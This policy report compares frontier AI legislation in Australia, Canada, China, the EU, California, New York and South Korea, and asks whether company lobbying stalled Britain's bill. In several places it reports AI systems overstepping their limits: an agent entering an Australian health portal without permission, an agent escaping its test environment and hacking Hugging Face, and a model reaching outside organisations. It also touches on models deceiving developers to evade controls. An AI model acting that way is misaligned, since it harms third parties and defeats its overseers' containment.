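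This was an awkward case for a policy of relying on existing law. No Australian consumer had bought a faulty product, and no Australian hospital or bank had misused a model. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Unauthorised computer access offences generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to get into the portal or knew at the time that it had.

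A defender of existing law could reply that one minor breach does not justify a new regulator. The government could instead add a reporting duty to its cyber security laws, which would have addressed most of ministers' complaints. This seems reasonable if the incident is taken alone, but less convincing if it was a warning about what more capable agents might do, because a reporting duty applies only after something has gone wrong.

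According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support the narrower measure, mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Kwon also described new monitoring that lets staff halt a training run if a model goes online without permission, which suggests that the agent in June was a model in training. If so, a requirement to test models before release might have come too late to prevent the breach.

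Parliament had set up the inquiry in August, under a bipartisan joint committee, before OpenAI disclosed the incident. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice that went further than incident reporting. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to require companies training AI in Australia to give the security agencies early access to new models.

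#### The rapid review

The government commissioned a rapid review of the incident in September and published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November. One was that the government consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended). Another concerned changes to criminal law, including a possible offence of failing to prevent harm. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) also mentions criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation.

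Albanese said that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations. This was less decisive than it sounds, because the government can accept a recommendation to consider a law and then decide against the law. The firmer commitments came in a separate announcement that day.

### Six duties and a regulator

Albanese promised that legislation would place six duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

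- maintain security controls throughout the development and deployment of their models;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government quickly of significant incidents;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- update their practices as the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with penalties, working with Australia's safety institute. The government has not set the size of the penalties.

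This is much closer than the guardrails were to the duties that people usually propose for frontier AI, since it includes access for testing, a published safety plan and incident reporting. How demanding these duties are depends on who would carry out the evaluations, whether they must take place before release, and whether the regulator could stop a release after a bad result. The government has not yet explained any of these details.

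The main change since July is whom the law would reach. Conditions on local training would not have covered a model trained abroad that then intruded on an Australian website. The November duties would apply to any frontier company that operates in Australia, though they could be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few staff or assets there. The guardrails covered businesses that use high-risk AI as well as those that develop it, but the six duties do not extend to businesses that only use it.

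The sequence suggests that the portal incident was a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Albanese was prime minister both when the government dropped the guardrails and when it promised the duties, so a change of leader cannot explain the difference. The incident cannot explain all of it either, because he had announced the standards in July, before OpenAI's disclosure in September. It seems that ministers had already decided to set conditions for AI companies, and that the incident made frontier safety a much larger part of those conditions.

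British ministers also had to respond to incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026, and they chose funding, guidance and an international agreement. Perhaps it mattered that the Australian case was easy for the public to follow, since it involved a government health website and a foreign company that had stayed silent for three months.

### When the Australian bill is due

Reports conflict about whether the promised bill has a date. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) gives a date of early 2027 and places the six duties in the planned AI Standards law. EconoTimes reported on 10 November that the government had not announced when it would introduce the legislation, and that more work and consultation would come first.

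The early 2027 date comes from a July press release, in which Prime Minister Albanese and his ministers wrote that the standards were "expected to be legislated early next year". They were referring to a law on data centres and AI training, four months before Albanese announced the six duties. The date applies to the duties only if ministers put them in the same bill. They may well do so, since on 10 November Albanese described the regulator as enforcing legislated AI standards. But the government has given no date for introducing a bill that contains the frontier duties.

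The target is also ambitious. As of late November there was no bill text, despite the headline on Mills's article that Australia "legislates" the duties. The government still has to decide which companies count as frontier developers, what an evaluation involves and how large the penalties are. If it consults on those questions first, it would have to work unusually quickly to have a complete law by early 2027. It consulted on the guardrails in September 2024 and had still not introduced a bill when it dropped them fifteen months later.

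The political conditions are better this time. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the joint committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including one for a safety regulator, which the committee noted Albanese had already promised. The committee also supported frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Because the committee has members from both main parties and backed both investment and regulation, the opposition should find it harder to attack the bill as hostile to business. Labor also doesn't have to face another election until 2028.

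Ministers could still disappoint the law's supporters without dropping it. Neely argues that because Australia is creating AI obligations piece by piece, each on its own timetable, none of them feels urgent. The government has already released draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Ministers could point to all of these as progress on AI while the frontier duties fell behind schedule.

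### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada got further than Britain or Australia. In June 2022 its Liberal government introduced Bill C-27, which included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill's other two parts would have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law and created a tribunal to hear privacy cases.

AIDA would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems. A company responsible for one would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, monitor whether its precautions worked, publish a plain description of the system, and notify the minister if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit and, if a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, ordered the company to stop using it or offering it to others. The power to halt a system is the strongest of the measures usually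 proposed for frontier AI, and the British and Australian governments have not included it in the duties they have described.

Breaches of the act's main duties could bring a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, with higher limits for the most serious offences.

But the bill did not define a high-impact system, leaving that to regulations that the government would write after the act passed. The government expected the regulations to take about two years, so the duties would not have started before 2025. Critics objected that the government had not consulted the public properly on the AI part before introducing it, and that the minister in charge of promoting the AI industry would also oversee its regulation.

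The bill then went out of date while Parliament was considering it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the bill's introduction, and a law organised around particular high-impact uses did not fit a model that people could use for almost anything. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee a long set of proposed amendments. They listed classes of high-impact system, such as those used in hiring or health care, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems.

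Parliament never adopted these amendments, so the bill as it stood did not cover general-purpose AI. The committee began its clause-by-clause review in spring 2024, starting with the privacy provisions. It got stuck on them, particularly on the proposed tribunal, and did not reach the AI part. Meanwhile, the government relied on a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which it had launched as a stopgap in September 2023.

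On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and that Parliament would be prorogued. Prorogation ended the session, and every government bill that had not passed died, including C-27. The direct cause of the lapse therefore had nothing to do with AI. But C-27 had spent two and a half years in the Commons without leaving committee, and an election was due later that year, so AIDA might have died a few months later even if Trudeau had not resigned.

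Combining AIDA with privacy legislation probably hurt its chances. The committee's disagreement over a privacy tribunal held up the rules for AI companies, just as the British government's plan for a "comprehensive" bill made its testing duty wait for a settlement on copyright. A separate AI bill might also have failed, because so much of AIDA was unfinished, but legislators would have had to debate the AI rules themselves.

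#### After the bill lapsed

A change of prime minister makes it easier to drop a bill, because the new government can start again without explaining why it withdrew anything. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025, won the April election and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In June Solomon said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on getting businesses to use AI and share in its economic benefits. He doubted the value of Canada acting alone while the United States and China showed little interest in constraints. He prioritized privacy legislation and left open whether any part of AIDA would return.

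The government then turned to strategy and narrower laws. In September 2025 Solomon set up a task force to advise on a new national AI strategy. In December the justice minister, Sean Fraser, introduced Bill C-16, a criminal justice bill. One provision would extend the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to sexual deepfakes. It would punish the person who shares the image but place no duty on the developer of a frontier model.

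A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also revived talk of legislation in Canada. In February 2026, after the shooting, the public learned that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. Federal ministers called the company in and warned that the government would act if OpenAI did not change its practices. The threatened legislation concerned when a company should report a dangerous user, whereas AIDA's general-purpose duties would have dealt mainly with whether a model is safe to release.

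Canada is a borderline case. Unlike Britain's government, Canada's introduced the law it had promised, so there is a full text to judge. But as in Britain, no developer ever had a duty under the act.

### China's general AI law

China fits the pattern even more loosely. Each year, the State Council publishes a legislative work plan listing the laws that ministries should prepare and those it expects to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most legislation between the congress's yearly meetings. The 2023 and 2024 plans both included a draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan had no AI law, only a vaguer commitment to advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI.

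An entry in such a plan is a weak public commitment, because ministries often carry items over from year to year and the entry gives only the name of the law. The State Council never published an official draft, so nobody outside government can be sure what duties the law would have placed on frontier developers.

A group of Chinese legal scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in 2023 that would have required permits for AI on a "negative list" of higher-risk products and services. Another group of scholars published a draft in 2024 with special duties for "critical" AI. These drafts show what experts close to the debate thought possible, but they are poor evidence of what the State Council intended, so treating them as the shelved law would exaggerate how much China gave up.

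The 2025 plan gave no reason for the omission. The government may have wanted to encourage the industry at a time of intense competition with the United States. A simpler explanation, which fits equally well, is that officials thought the technology was changing too fast for one comprehensive statute and already had other ways to control it. This explanation deserves more weight in China than it would elsewhere, because the government had been issuing binding rules throughout.

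#### Narrower rules that bind companies

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has led measures on particular uses of AI. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. Interim measures for generative AI services followed in August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

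The generative AI measures matter most for frontier models. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company tests its model against a large bank of questions before release, and officials may test it themselves. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered about 300 generative AI services. China therefore had a binding requirement for developers to submit to an official examination before launching a model to the public, which Britain had promised but not delivered.

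The standard behind the examination, however, largely covers what a model produces, including discrimination, violations of privacy and content that the authorities consider politically subversive. It was not designed mainly to test whether a model could escape its operator's control or help someone make a biological weapon. The measures also exempt developers that do not offer their service to the public in mainland China, so a company can train and use a very capable model internally without the examination.

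National legislation has also changed, though less than a general AI law would have required. In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law to add its first provision on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The provision commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets a direction for policy, and a frontier developer would find its duties in the Cyberspace Administration's more detailed measures.

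Like Britain, China promised a general AI law and did not produce one. But Chinese developers still need the regulator's approval to launch a public chatbot. The lack of a general law matters mostly for risks that the content rules don't cover, and for models that companies never offer to the public.

### The dropped laws compared

The table uses the stages set out earlier, from pledge to enforcement. Britain's row describes the testing bill that ministers reportedly planned in late 2024, because the public promise did not specify a duty.

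| Promise | Duty promised | Last stage reached | Official reason | Position now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom: law on the most powerful models, 2024 | Submit large models for testing by AISI, as reportedly planned | Pledge | At first, proposals needed refining; in December 2026, compulsory testing could cost Britain access to models | No bill; the business secretary rejects a legal duty of testing before release |
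| Australia: mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Ten duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Consultation | Existing laws are the foundation, with targeted changes where needed | Dropped in December 2025; six frontier duties promised in November 2026, with no bill text as of late that month |
| Canada: AIDA, 2022 | Reduce risks, report harm and obey orders to stop; duties for general-purpose systems proposed later | Introduction; stalled in a Commons committee | None specific to AI; the parliamentary session ended | Lapsed in January 2025; reviving it would take a new bill |
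| China: general AI law, in the plans for 2023 and 2024 | Never specified in an official published draft | Listed in a legislative plan | None given in the plan that omitted it | Absent from the 2025 plan; narrower binding rules apply to public AI services |

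## Which governments did pass laws on frontier AI, and what was different there?

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws that apply to frontier developers, but the laws differ greatly in strength. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a company to take a model off the market. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking a safety plan the company wrote. South Korea has suspended its fines until at least January 2027, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. So in early December 2026 only the EU and California could fine a frontier developer under these laws.

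### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, placed detailed duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and lending, and left most others alone. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

The European Parliament and the member governments were still working on the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and unlike Canada's legislators they managed to rewrite it. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for developers of large models to its version. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. France and Germany each had a young AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that they hoped would compete with American companies. In December negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier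 ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The act came into force on 1 August 2024.

A separate bill on frontier models would probably have had trouble passing in 2023, because the governments of the EU's three largest economies would have opposed it. But these governments wanted most of the AI Act, and they could have lost the rest of it by blocking the model rules altogether.

#### Duties and powers

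Under the EU's AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these harms. The act does not require developers to get official permission before releasing a model.

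These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It spent that year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still its first tool of choice. Most of the relevant companies had also signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

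Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

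#### The first test of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the autumn of 2026, covering security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both received one, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office reportedly judged them insufficient and could make a formal request, whereas a safety institute could only have asked again.

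The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to do so that month or in January, but the Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A case might fail because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that a company that lets a model escape, even during internal research, has not properly assessed the model's risks. Some lawyers doubt that the act covers internal research at all. If they are right, the strongest frontier AI law in force does not cover internal testing, where the most worrying incidents of 2026 occurred. Britain's planned testing bill might have had a similar gap, since a model can escape before anyone hands it over for testing.

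#### What the EU postponed or withdrew

The EU has also retreated, though mostly from other rules. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material.

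In February 2025 the Commission also announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. A revised directive on defective products, which now covers software, fills part of the gap.

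The EU has also introduced an AI law and then dropped it. But it delayed its rules on uses of AI while keeping its timetable for enforcing those on frontier models. Australia did the reverse in December 2025, when it relied on existing law for uses and dropped its plans for rules on models. Fear of regulation in general cannot easily explain both choices.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In August he amended it substantially in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

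In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards" to a large model even when somebody used it for basic tasks.

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. British ministers took nearly the opposite view in December 2026, putting international agreement first.

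Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report focused mainly on making companies disclose what they know. They drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. They also wanted developers to report incidents and discussed independent evaluation of models.

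Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed many of their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

#### What California gave up

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gives the text of SB 1047, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzes SB 53, so the two bills can be compared duty by duty. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or similarly grave harm.

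| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Adopt a plan before training that shows reasonable care to avoid critical harm, and follow it | Publish a plan that describes the company's own approach, and follow it |
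| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Release | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report at release that summarises the risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; the plan must describe the company's use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for incidents that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for incidents that cause actual harm; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
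| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board; the state's emergency services office receives reports |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; court orders and damages | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The biggest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. Such a case would have been hard to win because there was no agreed way to decide when a risk of catastrophe is "unreasonable", but a developer would have had to consider the possibility of a lawsuit before every release. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model with a serious risk if it publishes an honest account of that risk and follows its own plan.

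The fines also fell sharply. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computation for a model could have faced a fine of $100 million for a first harmful violation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a plan.

The change to incident reports matters for cases like those of summer 2026. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, causing modest damage and no injuries, SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the break-in within 72 hours. The bill counted a model's acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 probably requires a report of such a break-in only if the model deceived its developer to get around the controls, in a way that showed a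 materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Some of these concessions came late. The committee's analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns" from companies and trade groups, including cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030. Companies now also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing them.

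SB 53 still made voluntary safety commitments binding, though each company decides how demanding its own commitments are. Before the law, several frontier developers had published safety plans, but they could ignore or quietly rewrite them. Now a large developer can be fined for breaking its own plan or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, under the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. If it materially changes the plan, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

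Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047, that it ignored dangerous small models, also applies to SB 53, so it does not explain why he signed the later bill. SB 53 uses the same threshold of training computation to select models, and its revenue test leaves out more small developers. It does require the state's technology department to recommend better definitions each year, which may have helped. Newsom also had an expert report to rely on and another year of progress in AI to consider. But SB 53's duties were much lighter, and I would guess that this mattered more to him than the threshold.

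### New York's RAISE Act

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. The version the legislature passed resembled SB 1047 in some ways. It would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

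Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, took almost all the time she had to decide on the bill, which would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). She instead proposed replacing its text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53 (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

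New York's legislators at first refused to change the RAISE Act, then negotiated. Governor Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe releases and replaced a test based on the cost of computation with a revenue test of $500 million. They also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test may exempt some Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenues.

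But the final act is stronger than California's in a few respects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, to carry out the law. These developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners before developing or operating a frontier model in New York.

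Bores argued that the result proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". That is fair, but the governor had also shown that California's law would be the starting point for negotiations. A state that copies an existing law has less drafting to do, and companies find it harder to argue that they cannot comply.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly combined 19 AI bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the industry, with provisions on research, data centres and training, which helped it win votes from both main parties.

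The act requires companies to label AI-generated content and to take precautions with "high-impact" uses such as health care. A decree under the act sets a compute threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

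The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company that neglects the frontier duties can be fined only if it ignores a ministry order to fix the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year in which it would advise companies instead of fining them. It wanted to give them time to adjust, and Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready.

South Korea is therefore a weak counterexample to the British case. It has its own AI industry and passed a frontier AI law with little opposition, but perhaps only because the law posed so little threat. Combining safety with other matters also worked better there than in Britain or Canada, perhaps because subsidies for industry attract votes, while copyright and privacy bring further disputes.

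### Why American states acted and Congress did not

Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, which usually requires support from both parties. The parties also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state ones (pre-emption). Many companies wanted a single national standard, while supporters of state laws did not want to replace them with a weak federal law. In California and New York, by contrast, Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature, and a bill needed only a simple majority.

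Some Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws without first agreeing on federal requirements. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Another attempt late that year, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or put pressure on the states in other ways. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By bringing it closer to California's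 law, she weakened the complaint that companies would face fifty different sets of rules.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the two states as setting "de facto safety rules" for frontier AI companies in America. Under both laws, state officials can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

Trump sounded a little more open to federal rules in November 2026, but not consistently. Reuters reported early that month that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Both statements might be compatible with a light disclosure law, but probably not with a power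 to halt releases. The Congress that meets in January 2027 may test this.

### What set these governments apart

| Law | Who introduced the text | Frontier duties began | Largest fine | Power over releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
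| California's SB 53 | A state senator | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Two state legislators | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | None on safety grounds, but large developers must file a statement first |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mostly members of the National Assembly | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | 30 million won | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |

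The clearest difference from Britain is who controls the legislative agenda. Wiener, Gounardes and Bores did not need a governor's permission to introduce a bill or put it to a vote. Newsom stopped SB 1047, but he had to do it publicly and give reasons, after both houses had voted for it. His reasons then became a starting point for the next bill. In Britain, a private member's bill needs parliamentary time that the government mostly controls, so ministers have never had to reject a frontier AI bill.

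The European Commission has even more control over introduction than a British government does, since only it can normally propose EU laws. It helped that the EU was already considering an AI bill when ChatGPT appeared. Legislators could add frontier models by amendment, so the Commission did not have to decide whether to propose a new law when conditions were less favourable. But a pending bill is not enough to ensure success, as Canada's government tried the same approach with AIDA and failed.

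Lighter duties made passage easier in California and New York, where the governors accepted disclosure after resisting a ban on unsafe releases. They don't explain why the EU succeeded, since it passed the heaviest law of the four. They also don't explain very well why Britain failed to introduce a bill, because the one ministers reportedly planned in 2024 was also quite light. It did include compulsory testing by a state body, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. If the testing requirement was the obstacle, ministers could have proposed a law like California's, which mostly requires companies to publish plans and keep to them, but there is no public sign that they tried.

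It is harder to say whether having the developers at home helps or hurts a government trying to pass a law. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, which gave the state more to lose but also made its law difficult to avoid. The EU regulates mainly American companies, and the governments that fought hardest against its rules on AI models included two with developers of their own. Britain has a smaller market than the EU and fewer frontier developers than California, which could make legislating riskier for its government. But New York is not the main home of the frontier developers either, and its legislators passed a law anyway.

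## Did lobbying by AI companies stop the bills?

AI companies had plenty of access to British ministers while the promised bill was being delayed, but no published document or named witness shows that they talked ministers out of it. The evidence that companies changed frontier AI legislation is stronger in California, where a law passed.

Lobbying stopped a bill if the government would have introduced it had companies not lobbied. Meetings alone don't show this, because a minister who plans to regulate a company has good reason to meet it. A minister could well drop a bill for fear of driving companies away, even if no company asked. Political scientists call this structural power, the influence that firms have because governments want their investment, and it is separate from lobbying.

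Critics of the industry often go further and allege regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, companies that persuaded a government to drop a bad bill would not have captured it. So even proof that lobbying stopped Britain's testing bill would not show whether the bill was a good idea.

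### Who met British ministers, and when

*Whatever happened to the AI Bill?* (Horten, 2024) relays a Financial Times report that Peter Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, discussed the AI bill with Google, Microsoft and Apple in late July 2024. That was after the King's Speech, so the meeting cannot explain why the speech named no AI bill. The government was still reported to be planning a bill by the end of the year, so if the companies objected, they did not immediately persuade it to drop the plan.

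The government reportedly pulled the bill from the speech at the last minute, and it is unclear why. In *From Sunak to Starmer*, Nover quotes a tech leader's "suspicion" that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". The tech leader was guessing at the ministers' own priorities and did not claim to have lobbied them. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested a more mundane reason, that each department gets only a limited number of bills per session.

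British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a line on the purpose of each. One list (DSIT, 2025) covers the last quarter of 2024, when ministers planned to publish the bill, and another (DSIT, 2025) covers the quarter in which newspapers reported the first delay. The table shows some of Kyle's meetings alongside the state of the bill.

| Date | Kyle met | Stated subject | State of the bill |
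| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late July 2024 | Google, Microsoft, Apple | A prospective AI bill, according to the Financial Times | Planned for the end of the year |
| 23–25 October 2024 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others | The tech and AI sectors, "including regulatory environment, and investment opportunities" | Planned before Christmas |
| 19–20 December 2024 | Scale AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and others | The UK's position on AI and the US tech landscape | Unpublished, though Kyle had suggested that month that work was advanced |
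| 10 February 2025 | The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | AI in the UK, with AI policy on the agenda for Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Two weeks before The Guardian reported a delay |
| 21 March 2025 | Anthropic and Nvidia, separately | Several subjects, including regulation | Already delayed |

The October meetings fit the lobbying explanation fairly well. Eight of the most important AI companies discussed regulation with the responsible minister over three days, and the bill then missed its date. But Donald Trump won the American election on 5 November, between those meetings and the delay, and the unnamed Labour sources who explained the delay to The Guardian cited him.

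The department did not mention the AI bill in any of Kyle's entries for the two quarters, though it did mention other bills. For example, Kyle met the security company Darktrace on 16 December "to discuss the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill". This is slight evidence that the AI bill was not the main subject of the other meetings, but discussions of the "regulatory environment" could easily have included it.

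Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft from July to December 2024. UKTN (2025) reported that DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of that year, more often than they met any other company.

Much of this contact would probably have happened even if Labour had never promised an AI bill. The companies were potential investors in British data centres and suppliers of AI to public services, and Kyle's meetings with them in early January 2025 were about a government plan to expand the use of AI. He met Anthropic four times in the first quarter of 2025, once to sign a partnership agreement. In the last quarter of 2024, the only meeting he recorded as about "AI safety and regulation" was with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has long argued for stronger rules.

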